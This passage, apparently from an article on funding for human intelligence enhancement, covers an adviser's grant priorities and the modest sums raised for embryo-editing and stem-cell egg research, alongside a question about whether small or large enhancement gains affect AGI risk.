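Benson-Tilsen was one of the advisers who would recommend grants. He was most interested in methods that could make people geniuses, and much less interested in small gains. He wanted more evidence of safety before supporting attempts to copy a human brain in software. He was also open to funding research on whether enhancement would raise or lower the risk from AGI, and said his own essays had left much of that work undone.

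Other sums have also been modest. In early 2025, Denecke and Korpan were seeking $8 million for their company. The biologist Sergiy Velychko needed $4 million to test in monkeys a method that might turn edited stem cells into embryos, and the two had raised only about $100,000 for him. Conception, a company trying to make human eggs from stem cells, had raised $38 million, helped by the prospect of treating infertility.

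Embryo selection already has a growing market, so companies can use sales revenue to fund work on small gains. Research on large gains depends more on donors and on investors who can wait for a return. If small, widespread gains would make the race riskier than large ones would, the market is currently funding the riskier kind first.
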